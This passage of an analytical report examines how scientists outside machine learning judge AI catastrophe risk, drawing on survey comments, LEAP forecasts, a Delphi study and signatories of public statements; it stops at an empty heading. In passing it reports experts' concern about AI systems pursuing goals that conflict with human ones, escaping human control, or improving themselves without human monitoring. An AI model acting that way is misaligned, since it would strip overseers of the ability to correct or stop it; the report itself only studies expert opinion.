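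Nobody asked these mathematicians how likely an AI catastrophe is, but some of them wrote about it anyway. Brandenberger and colleagues printed about 120 of the written comments, a randomly chosen half, and seven of these mention human extinction or clearly allude to it.

Three of the seven were comments on the list of problems. One respondent felt odd about ticking anything except the last box, because many informed people seem to think that everyone will die within a few years. Another called it "parochial" to worry about what AI means for mathematics specifically. A third found it hard to worry about whether mathematics would still be rewarding in ten years when there might be no people left to do it. Elsewhere, a respondent compared mathematicians to a dinosaur worrying that the incoming meteor's shadow will spoil a trip to the beach.

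Seven out of 120 should not be read as the share of mathematicians who fear extinction. The same person may have written more than one comment, and people who write long comments on surveys may be unusually worried. The prompts were also about jobs, research and the health of mathematics, which would have kept the number down. In a comment on funding and hiring, one respondent mentions being concerned about human extinction and then writes, "but I'll focus on math issues". Others with the same concern may have written only about the math issues.

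Another respondent said they had never thought about the wider ethical issues until the survey asked about them, so silence can also mean having no opinion.

The comments also suggest where these beliefs come from. The respondent who felt odd about the boxes appealed to what "informed and thoughtful people" believe, not to an argument about how AI works. Another referred to extinction scenarios in the media. It is reasonable for a topologist to defer to people who know more, but her opinion is then not independent evidence. If outside scientists take their estimates from machine learning researchers, their agreement with those researchers adds little to the case that the risk is real.

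Others would probably be hard to persuade that AI poses a catastrophic risk. One respondent thought AI "deeply incompetent at original research" and suspected that mathematicians who praised it were crediting it with their own ideas. This person did not mention extinction, but would presumably want evidence that AI had dangerous abilities before discussing whether its goals might be dangerous.

The most informative comment for anyone recruiting mathematicians into AI safety came from a respondent who was considering the move. This person would do it only if they became worried enough about existential risk from AI and also came to believe that the move would make a difference. A recruiter who talks only about the risk may lose someone who is already worried but doubts that moving would help.

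### The risks on the lists

The table lists the risks or issues that respondents could choose from or raised themselves. If news outlets have reported only part of a poll's results, the last column refers to that part.

| Poll | Risks or issues | Extinction, loss of control or mass casualties? |
|---|---|---|
| Nature, 2026 | Unspecified risks of using AI tools to analyse data and literature | Not in the reported questions |
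| Elsevier, 2024 | None: general feelings about AI tools | Not in the reported questions |
| Wiley | None: use of AI tools and openness to them | Not in the reported questions |
| SciPinion, 2024 | None: degree of optimism or concern about AI in one's own field | Not in the reported questions |
| Microbiology Society, 2026 | Raised by respondents: over-reliance, fabricated data and references, plagiarism, data protection, environmental impact | Not among the reported concerns |
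| Owens and colleagues, 2026 | AI, public trust, climate change, education of scientists, barriers to access, federal funding, other funding, indirect costs of grants, research integrity, visas for scholars, visas for students | No |
| European Research Council, 2023: AI in science | Bias, reliance on correlations, lack of transparency, lost jobs, inequality, skills shortage, intrusive or discriminatory uses, dominance of large companies, concentration outside the EU, misuse | Partly: "bio hazard" is an example of misuse |
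| European Research Council, 2023: generative AI | False information, research integrity, over-reliance, intellectual property, dependence on commercial providers, data access, diluted responsibility, peer review | No |
| Brandenberger and colleagues, 2026 | Problems for mathematics, including reviewing, access to computing power and loss of expertise; broader implications beyond mathematics | Only as part of the broader implications |
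| Times Higher Education, 2017 | Open question about the biggest threat to humankind | Yes, if a laureate chose to name it |

The AIP's list leaves out human extinction from AI, but it also leaves out pandemics and nuclear war, so the omission should not be read as a sign that physicists think such an extinction is impossible.

Pollsters could fill this gap with an existing question. At least three surveys have already used the 2023 statement on extinction risk, which hundreds of prominent people signed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes one of them, conducted at a public event at Harvard, and reports that in the other two, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with the statement in July 2023 and about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. Including the same statement in the next AIP survey would show how physicists compare with voters. To learn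 how likely physicists think extinction is, the AIP would also need to ask for a probability by a stated date.

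## Mixed expert panels in 2026

Two studies from 2026 collected probabilities of an AI catastrophe from people in several fields. LEAP combines economists with computer scientists, industry staff and policy researchers. Saeri and colleagues accepted almost anyone with experience of AI risk, whatever their training. Both studies therefore include some scientists from outside machine learning, but the headline figures pool all respondents, so it is hard to tell what those scientists think.

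### Who is on LEAP

For LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to recruit the experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult about AI. Murphy and colleagues describe them as highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and influential policy experts. LEAP's members probably have more varied reasons for taking part than the XPT's experts, who had signed up for a four-month debate about existential risk. LEAP also takes less time, with the median expert spending 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

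The table shows the panel at its founding in 2025 and the turnout for one early survey according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025).

| Group | Founding experts | Answered wave 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and think tanks | 119 | 97 |
| Computer scientists | 76 | 63 |
| Industry | 76 | 57 |
| Economists | 68 | 60 |
| Total | 339 | 277 |

Of the 68 economists, 54 were professors. Twenty of the industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The policy group included people from both Brookings, a general think tank, and Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI.

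Economists are the only group clearly made up of outside scientists. Biologists and physicists have no category of their own. Some policy researchers will also be outside scientists, since think tanks employ political scientists and the occasional biologist, but the institute classifies them by employer. Outside scientists therefore make up between 20% of the panel (the economists alone) and 55% (the economists and everyone in policy), plus perhaps a few people in industry.

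The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Most of the public group were especially engaged participants in earlier research, and the institute reweights their answers to match the US population.

Murphy and colleagues report no systematic differences between the four groups of experts in the first three waves. The institute compared every pair of groups on each question about the speed or extent of AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 20. This is some evidence against the common idea that economists expect much less of AI than computer scientists do, so a recruiter shouldn't assume that an economist needs persuading that AI will matter.

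It is weaker evidence that the groups agree closely. With 60 economists and 63 computer scientists, the shares of the two groups above a given level would have to differ by about 18 percentage points to be statistically significant. The questions were also about topics such as electricity use, mathematics and hours worked with AI, so economists and computer scientists could expect the same progress and still disagree about whether AI will kill anyone.

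### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

In Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute did ask how likely AI is to cause a global catastrophe, which again means killing over a tenth of humanity within five years. Experts gave one set of answers for a world where AI progress up to 2030 is slow and AI is just a capable assistant to human workers, and another for a world where progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The institute reports these medians.

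| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute calls this a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is correct for 2050 and 2100. For 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold, though from a very low base.

Even in the rapid scenario, only one of the ten percentage points falls before the end of 2030, and half of them fall after 2050. If these forecasts are taken at face value, the median expert thinks the world would probably survive at least the first few decades with machines that outperform everyone. A recruiter who tells an economist that such machines would almost certainly kill us soon after they arrive is making a much stronger claim than most of this panel accepts.

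In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and frighten governments into imposing protections before one that large could happen.

The experts also estimated the probability of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause. In the rapid-progress scenario, the median was 15% by 2100, compared with 10% for AI alone. The institute calculated AI's share of each expert's total, and the median share was about two-thirds in the rapid scenario and 30% in the slow one. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so entangled with every other danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Some of the 10% may therefore reflect wars and epidemics in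 which AI plays a part, rather than AI systems that escape control.

The institute's summary of wave 9 reports superforecasters' and the public's answers only for the smaller "major harm event" (50 deaths or $100 billion in damage). The median superforecaster put the chance of such an event by 2050 at 70%, the median expert at 62% and the median member of the public at 35%. Forecasters most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

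Superforecasters were thus slightly more pessimistic than experts, the reverse of the pattern in the XPT. This doesn't show that superforecasters have changed their minds, because the events are too different. A person can easily think that an event that kills 50 people is likely and that one that kills 800 million is close to impossible.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the previous wave, a few weeks earlier, only 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters. Yet the public gave the lowest probability of a major harm event, and superforecasters, the most optimistic group, gave the highest. This is a good reason not to infer a scientist's estimate of catastrophe from her answer to a poll like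 Nature's.

LEAP's experts were less pessimistic than the AI experts in the XPT, whose median for a catastrophe of the same size by 2100 was 12% without any assumption about progress. LEAP's median was below 12% even in the rapid scenario. Including economists and policy researchers may have lowered it, as may recruiting people for their prominence. The pooled medians can't separate these explanations.

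The institute planned to devote the next wave to the benefits of AI, so wave 9 remains the panel's most direct evidence on catastrophe.

### The dispute over the scenario question

Combining the forecasts for the slow and rapid scenarios into a single probability requires knowing how likely the experts think each scenario is. The best-known figure is 23% for rapid progress, from the first wave in summer 2025, but critics showed that it probably isn't a probability.

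Murphy and colleagues' questionnaire described three scenarios and asked experts what percentage of LEAP's panellists would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the general level of AI progress. The average expert's answer was 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. Murphy and colleagues originally reported these predicted vote shares as the chances that the world in 2030 would most closely mirror each scenario. The two are different, since someone who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain, rather than 55% confident, that she will win the election.

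Suppose an economist thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. Her best forecast of the share is

0.20 × 90% + 0.80 × 10% = 26%.

By the same arithmetic, an economist who answered 23% would think rapid progress had only a 16% chance. Someone who expected the panel to choose at random would answer 33%, whatever she thought about AI.

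Few respondents are likely to have done this calculation in the middle of a long questionnaire. The scenario descriptions ran to more than three pages, and at least one superforecaster later said they had answered with a personal probability instead. The 23% may therefore be an average of answers to two or three different questions.

Critics also objected to the scenarios. Even in the slow one, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Respondents who expected less progress had no lower option, and the label "slow" may have led them to treat substantial progress as the minimum. A member of the institute's team replied that respondents were asked for the "best match", so the slow scenario also covers anything slower and the rapid one anything faster. Some respondents had complained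 that the slow scenario had already arrived.

The institute accepted the main criticism and corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. But it defended asking about other panellists' choices. It argued that people in 2030 may well disagree about whether progress was rapid, so a direct question about progress could never be scored, whereas the panel's votes can be counted. Karger also argued that the panel's verdict is more useful than that of an individual who will say "rapid" no matter what happens. He pointed out that this was one question in a long report whose main findings were each supported by several pieces of evidence.

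Karger is right that the rest of the report still holds, and scoring forecasts is worth some awkwardness. But the critics suggested a better way to learn what experts believe, which is to ask people directly for their own probability of each scenario and then add a second question about the panel that the institute can score.

The dispute matters less for estimates of catastrophic risk than for forecasts of AI progress. In wave 9, experts assumed that a scenario had happened, so their risk estimates of 2% for the slow scenario and 10% for the rapid one don't depend on how likely anyone thought each scenario was. The dispute only affects an overall estimate that combines the scenarios, and the effect is modest. Moving ten percentage points of probability from the slow scenario to the rapid one raises the overall risk by 2100 by 0.10 × (10% − 2%), or 0.8 percentage points.

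The age of the 23% may be a bigger problem than its wording. In the first waves, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of open problems in mathematics. AI generated a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, as Brandenberger and colleagues recount. The experts already expected slightly more from AI by that spring, when the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question about its impact by 2040. On a ten-point scale where electricity is an eight, their average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. If the panel now thinks rapid progress is more likely, its overall estimate of the risk should be closer to the 10% than it was a year ago.

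### The Delphi study of 272 experts

A Delphi study is a survey in several rounds. Participants answer separately, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The method lets people learn from one another without deferring to whoever is most senior or talks the most. It also helps remove disagreements that arise only from different readings of a question.

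Saeri and colleagues ran three survey rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and published the results in June 2026. After the first round, participants saw other people's comments, summaries of those comments, and charts of the panel's ratings. AI wrote at least some of the summaries. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

The team recruited experts by emailing people from its own database, asking participants to nominate colleagues, approaching professional networks and posting a public form where people could nominate themselves. The first two methods produced 826 invitations and 163 completed surveys, so roughly 100 of the 272 experts must have come through the networks or the form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who nominate themselves for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

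The panel's disciplines are largely unknown because the team recorded where people worked and which AI risks they knew about, but did not report what they had trained in. About 45% of those who named an employer worked at universities and 24% at other research organisations, while only nine people worked for frontier AI companies. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* adds that the panel included risk managers from banks, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, and government policymakers.

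The paper's author list shows the mixture better, because many of the authors took part as experts. Their affiliations include a philosophy department in Pretoria, a faculty of economics in Warsaw and an animal welfare programme in British Columbia, along with many computer science laboratories. The panel therefore surely included outside scientists. But 269 of the 272 experts had at least two years of professional experience with AI risk, so even the philosophers and economists among them were unusual in their professions.

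### Eighteen risks at 10% or more

The experts considered 24 risks in seven groups: discrimination and toxic content, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, people's relationship with AI, social and environmental harm, and failures of AI systems. Experts rated only the risks in their own specialities, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

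The experts' forecasts covered the five years up to late 2030. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible damage, such as the global collapse of democracy. Experts first answered for a "business as usual" scenario, in which nobody adds new protections against AI risks. For 18 of the 24 risks, they put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more.

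They also answered for a scenario in which organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. In that scenario, only five risks stayed above 10%, but none fell below 5%. The table shows the risks for which the paper gives both figures or allows a close estimate.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
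| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The other two risks that stayed above 10% were environmental harm, at 12%, and inequality and unemployment, at 11%.

Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues estimated that mitigation would remove a little under half of the risk from weapons and cyberattacks. The biosecurity specialists in the 2025 study thought that two safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI added, but the Forecasting Research Institute had told them exactly which safeguards to assume. Saeri and colleagues kept their description short to avoid steering people. They accept that experts may have imagined quite different policies, and someone pessimistic about governments could have taken "pragmatic" to mean weak.

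The 21.5% estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2030 is far higher than LEAP's 0.08% to 1%. Most of the gap probably comes from different thresholds for catastrophe. LEAP's definition requires hundreds of times as many deaths, and a financial loss alone does not meet it.

LEAP's smaller harm event is a fairer comparison with the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, because it has the same $100 billion threshold and requires only 50 deaths. The median expert gave it a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it did happen, a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying these gives about a 15% chance by 2031. This event should be far more likely than a catastrophe in the Delphi study because its threshold for deaths is lower, yet the Delphi panel gave a higher probability to a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone.

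This is partly because one study counts intangible damage and the other does not. The Delphi study also counts losses that build up gradually. One expert on discrimination thought it would be hard to keep the harm from biased AI systems below $20 billion a year, which adds up to $100 billion in five years without any single disaster. The Delphi panel may also be more pessimistic because its members chose to work on AI risk and rated their own specialities.

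The two studies also average answers differently, with LEAP using medians and the Delphi study using means. If four-fifths of a panel answered 7% and the other fifth answered 80%, the median would be 7% but the mean would be 21.6%, almost exactly the Delphi figure for dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues report that experts diverged sharply on the probability of catastrophe, so the mean may well be far from the typical answer.

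In their comments, experts disagreed deeply about AI systems that pursue their own goals. Some thought that current methods for controlling such systems were clearly inadequate. Others replied that AI has no goals of its own and that any harm would come from the human values built into it. The 17% is therefore an average across people who disagree about whether the idea of this danger is even coherent. The team set formal criteria for consensus on who is vulnerable and who is responsible, but not on how severe the harm would be, so it would be wrong to report that the experts agreed on a list of 18 risks.

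The 18 figures can't be added up either. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85%.

If the same disaster accounted for the risk in every category, the combined probability would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability, and they warn readers against inferring that it is high. The categories overlap heavily. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. MIT Sloan explains that competitive dynamics is a condition that can make other risks worse, rather than a harmful use of AI in itself. A race between companies that ended in a cyberattack might therefore appear in three rows of the table.

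### What pooling hides

LEAP at least identifies its economists, but its pooled median is very weak evidence of what they believe. When the 339 answers are ranked from lowest to highest, the median is the 170th. If all 68 economists thought an AI catastrophe was impossible, their zeros would take the first 68 places, and the median would be the 102nd answer among the other 271 experts, at about the 38th percentile of that group. If the economists were all certain of catastrophe, the median would be at about the 63rd percentile of that group.

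Even if every economist gave a lower estimate than all the other experts, or a higher one, the overall median would therefore be only somewhat below or above the other experts' median. The overall median might not move at all, since many people round their answers to figures like 5% or 10%. So the published median of 10% in the rapid scenario is compatible with a median among economists of either 1% or 30%.

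The same problem applies to policy researchers. If economists were relaxed about AI and think tank staff were very worried, their answers could largely cancel out, and the pooled figure would describe neither group. The earlier finding of no systematic differences between the groups makes such a split less likely, but it comes from questions about progress and adoption. Karger and colleagues' separate survey of economists does not rule out a split either, because it asked about growth and employment, not mass death.

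Pooling is a worse problem in the Delphi study, because readers don't know how many of its experts work outside machine learning. The group of experts also varies by risk. The 12% for environmental harm comes from at most 34 experts, and few of them may have been among the 84 who claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks. Any difference between the figures for those two risks may therefore partly reflect who answered.

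The Forecasting Research Institute could publish LEAP's median forecasts for catastrophe by group without asking panellists any more questions. It knows which group each panellist belongs to and has already published medians by group for earlier forecasts. Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, which may make it possible to separate university researchers from company staff. Separating economists from engineers would require asking the experts what they trained in.

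## Signatories of public statements on AI risk

LEAP's pooled medians don't show what its economists think, whereas public statements list their signatories by name, usually with a job title. For example, an astronomer at Yale and an infectious disease specialist at Stanford both signed a warning about extinction. But signatories accept wording that somebody else chose, and none of the main statements on AI risk contains a probability.

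### What the texts ask for

The shortest of these texts is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (May 2023), a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as nuclear war. The center did not ask signers to agree on how large the risk is or what to do about it. The headline of the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further and put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". A physicist could easily think that both dangers are priorities but that one is ten times as large as the other.

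Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* in September 2025 during the United Nations General Assembly. The call urges governments "to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI" by the end of 2026. It lists dangers ranging from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment and warns that humans may find it harder to keep control, but it doesn't mention extinction. The organisers don't ask signers to endorse a specific red line, so some may sign to keep AI away from nuclear launch decisions and others mainly to protect children from chatbots.

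In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, published its Statement on Superintelligence. The statement called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, and strong public support (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) described this as a call for a ban on research. But Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, told the institute that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

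Calling a risk a priority, asking for a prohibition and giving a probability are different acts. A physicist who puts the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 1% could sign the 2023 statement. She could also sign the Red Lines call if she thought a treaty was a worthwhile precaution, and the superintelligence statement if she thought a 1% risk was too high to allow, as any regulator would if an aircraft had that chance of crashing on its first flight.

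People with very different estimates of extinction risk could sign the superintelligence statement or refuse to. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt explained his support for it by complaining about AI that will "groom our kids" and make a fortune from advertising. Someone with that complaint could sign while putting the probability of extinction at zero, while a physicist who puts it at 30% might refuse because she thinks a prohibition would be impossible to enforce.

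### How the organisers checked signatures

The Center for AI Safety verified its signers by email or personal contact. The Red Lines organisers invited people and organisations "of significant standing or achievement", reviewed every submission and sent a confirmation email. Their list is therefore short, with just over 300 prominent people.

Far more people signed the superintelligence statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatures, and the Future of Life Institute later showed a total of 134,015. For another of its open letters, the institute says it verifies email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has staff review the signatures. In *Statement on Superintelligence*, plex (2025) asked on launch day whether the total also included people who signed through the campaign site Eko, apparently with lighter checks. This matters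 for anyone using the total, but not for the famous signers the institute names.

These checks are mainly meant to show that a signer is real and intended to sign, so readers must work out each person's field themselves. The *Leiden Declaration*, a 2026 text by mathematicians about AI and their profession rather than catastrophe, makes this easier. It lists many signers with an ORCID, an identifier that links researchers to their publications. If statements on AI risk did the same, outsiders could classify signers by what they publish.

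### Which scientists signed

The Center for AI Safety labels nearly everyone on its list as either an "AI Scientist" or an "Other Notable Figure". The counts below exclude the AI scientists and assign each remaining person to a discipline only if it is the main field in their job title. They cover the first several hundred names on the list as of October 2024.

By this rule, the signatories include 18 physicists and astronomers, seven economists, seven biologists or geneticists, one chemist and more than 20 philosophers. The physicists include Martin Rees of Cambridge, and the biologists include Kevin Esvelt of MIT.

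The rule misses some people. Erik Brynjolfsson is a well-known economist, but his title on the list refers to an AI institute at Stanford. Avi Loeb, a Harvard astrophysicist, is listed as a "Professor of Science". Max Tegmark trained as a physicist but is listed as an "AI Scientist", which is reasonable given his current work. The counts are therefore low, though the true number of physicists, counted here as 18, is probably not in the hundreds.

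Nobel laureates are easier to classify because each prize is awarded in a specific field. The table lists AI researchers separately, since Hinton won his prize in physics and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, won his in chemistry. Both won after signing the 2023 statement.

| Field of prize | Statement on AI Risk | Red Lines | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | None | Hopfield, Parisi | Mather, Wilczek |
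| Chemistry | None | Doudna | None |
| Medicine | None | None | None |
| Economics | None | Acemoglu, Hart, Stiglitz | Acemoglu |
| AI researchers with a science prize | Hassabis, Hinton | Hinton | Hinton |

That makes eight laureates from outside AI, or seven without John Hopfield, a physicist who shared Hinton's prize for work on neural networks. The Red Lines organisers advertise 15 winners of Nobel prizes or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Six of the 15 are in the first four rows of the table, and the others are four computer scientists, including Hinton, and five people with a connection to the peace prize. Two of those five, Jean Jouzel and Riccardo Valentini, are environmental scientists who shared in the peace prize through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, so counting scientists by prize category alone would miss them.

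No medicine laureates signed, although the Red Lines call mentions engineered pandemics, which medical researchers would be expected to worry about. But one signatory, Jennifer Doudna, helped develop the gene-editing tool CRISPR and has the relevant knowledge, though her prize is in chemistry. So few laureates signed that the absence may only reflect whom the organisers knew.

### From signatures to proportions

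If *n* people from a discipline of *N* members sign a text, at least *n*/*N* of the discipline was willing to endorse it. Suppose there are 100,000 physicists and astronomers in the world. The 18 on the 2023 list then give a lower bound of

18 / 100,000 = 0.018%.

The signatures give only a lower bound on the share willing to sign, which could be anywhere from 0.018% to 100%. The other 99,982 may have rejected the statement, or they may all agree with it and never have seen it.

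The lower bound is higher for laureates because there are few of them. If there are still about 235 living laureates in science, medicine and economics, as there were in 2017, the eight signatories from outside AI are 3.4% of the total. They didn't all sign the same text, so this is the minimum share who would endorse at least one of the three statements, not the share who think extinction is likely.

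Only known refusals can lower the upper bound on a group's support for a statement. If *r* people in a group of *N* decline because they disagree with the text, at most 1 − *r*/*N* of the group endorses it. If an organiser wrote to all 235 laureates and 47 replied that they disagreed, at most 80% could be supporters. The organisers could make their lists much more informative by publishing how many people they approached and how many declined.

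The Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Mainau Declaration 2024 on Nuclear Weapons* (2024) has 104 laureate signatories, including John Mather, who also signed the superintelligence statement. Laureates may well worry much more about nuclear weapons than about AI, but the number of signatures does not establish this, because Lindau runs a conference for laureates and can reach them more easily than an AI nonprofit can.

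A signature is also much better evidence about the signer than a missing signature is about everyone else. Suppose half of the 100,000 physicists put AI extinction risk at 1% or more, and call them the worried half. Suppose that 2% of the worried physicists sign a statement and 0.2% of the others do. Then 1,000 worried physicists and 100 others sign, so the probability that a given signer is worried is

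1,000 / 1,100 ≈ 91%.

Of the 98,900 physicists who don't sign, 49,000 (49.5%) are worried. A signature raises the probability that a physicist is worried from 50% to 91%, but a missing one lowers it by only half a percentage point. These signing rates are invented, and the 91% depends heavily on them, but a missing signature has little effect whenever few physicists in either the worried or the unworried half sign.

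### Economists and laureates in July 2026

Economists produced the largest recent statement by outside scientists. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates. The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare* names Daron Acemoglu, Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Ben Bernanke among them.

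The letter was about the economy, not extinction. AP reported that it warns of "large-scale job displacement" and raises the possibility of major gains in living standards. The MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026) quotes the letter's main demand, that economists, policymakers and technology leaders "must act now to understand the economics of transformative AI". An economist who thinks an AI catastrophe is impossible could readily sign a letter with that demand.

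Sunil (2026), in *Nobel Prize winners, former Google CEO sound alarm on AI*, reports that both Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun signed the letter. Bengio had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, while LeCun is one of the best-known critics of the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. Since both signed, the letter doesn't help distinguish economists who are worried about AI from those who aren't.

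Two of the four organisers, Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek, had also signed the 2023 statement. Economists who write about jobs may also worry about extinction, so a recruiter can't infer scepticism from an interest in the labour market. But the other signers may not share the two organisers' views.

The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), also known as the Rome Declaration, relates more closely to catastrophe. It came out of a meeting at the Vatican and asks governments, companies and international organisations to "enable coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development". It also opposes letting AI systems improve themselves without human involvement unless people can monitor and stop them. One passage groups "ungoverned AI" with nuclear weapons "and other existential threats".

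*AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin, 2026) reports that more than a dozen laureates signed the declaration. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports that over 200 people took part in the meeting, including laureates in peace, medicine, economics and physics. The declaration's text doesn't list names, and attendance at the meeting doesn't show which fields the laureates who signed came from.

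The Rome Declaration also combines two causes. Because it calls for the complete elimination of nuclear weapons, a laureate could sign it out of concern for disarmament alone, or could fear AI and still decline to sign because they believe in nuclear deterrence. Brian Schmidt, the astrophysicist who brought up loss of control in the 2017 laureate poll, was a participant. Clarke quotes his view that bringing the different groups together "has clarified the risk", which suggests he takes the subject seriously but doesn't show how large he thinks the risk is.

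### The insiders' letter

Later that month, employees of leading AI companies published a statement of their own. It had 1,134 signers at launch, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The website of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) listed 1,171, and according to Clarke, the total later passed 1,300.

The signers see "a real risk" that AI progress will outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They are asking for the ability to slow development, not for an actual slowdown. ABC7 New York's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) does not make this distinction, but Stan's headline does.

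The signers' comments on the website show how much their views differ. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed to help establish common knowledge about "the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote about a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and said that survival requires people to coordinate and slow down. Each counts as one signature, though Gao is plainly much more alarmed.

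These insiders have seen systems that the public hasn't, so they know more than a chemist about how fast AI is improving. Some may have risked annoying their managers by signing, but Anthropic employees risked little, because the company's chief executive and several of its co-founders also signed. Outside scientists have less to gain or lose from a slower AI industry, so their motives are simpler, but this doesn't make their judgement better.

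### Who declined, and why

Refusals are harder to find than signatures because people who decline to sign seldom say so publicly. The Center for AI Safety noted in 2023 that no leaders from Meta had signed its statement. LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, argues that intelligent machines wouldn't have an inherent drive to preserve themselves. In his case the missing signature does reflect disagreement, but readers know this from what he has said elsewhere.

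Three years later Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which doesn't mention extinction. Zhao is also a different person, so the signature doesn't show a change of mind about extinction.

Sceptics have also organised. In July 2023 BCS, the British professional body for computing, published an open letter that called AI a force for good and not a threat to humanity, and more than 1,300 people signed it. Comparing the number of signatures on different statements wouldn't measure the balance of opinion, because the organisers approached different people.

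A scientist can also decline to sign without rejecting the risk. Some commentators suspected that AI companies' leaders signed the 2023 statement for publicity or to shape regulation in their favour, and a biologist who shared that suspicion might not want her name beside theirs. Others may think letters achieve nothing. Semafor reports that Silicon Valley ignored the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 call for a six-month halt to AI training.

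### Are signatures good evidence?

The best argument for taking signatures seriously is that people sign in public. A physicist who estimates the risk at 5% in an anonymous survey never has to defend the number, even if she made it up on the spot. If she signs a statement about extinction, her colleagues can find her name and ask her to justify it. The Center for AI Safety wrote its statement partly because people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, which implies that doing so had consequences for them. Signatures also identify people's fields, which most of the large surveys in this area do not. They are enough to show that some serious scientists outside AI worry about extinction.

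However, signing carries less reputational risk as the list grows. The first physicist to sign may have looked eccentric, but that is less likely for someone joining thousands of others, including Hinton, Bengio and a few Nobel laureates. Many signers may also be deferring to those names, in which case their signatures add little independent judgement. Organisers decide whom to approach, and signers then choose whether to take part, as respondents to an open poll do. Some people also sign several statements, so adding up the lists would count them more than once. Acemoglu, for example, signed the Red Lines call, the superintelligence statement and the economists' letter.

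Signatures are weaker evidence when the question is what most scientists outside machine learning believe. Eighteen physicists don't represent their profession, so their signatures can't be used to estimate its median view. But a recruiter needs particular people rather than an average, and may find a list of biologists and physicists willing to discuss extinction in public more useful than a survey.

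## How question wording changes the answer

Surveys ask about AI catastrophe in different words, so two surveys can get different numbers from people who believe the same things. This is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by a question's wording or format rather than by a change in belief. The best way to measure one is to give different wordings to groups chosen at random, since their beliefs should differ only by chance.

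### Three versions of one question

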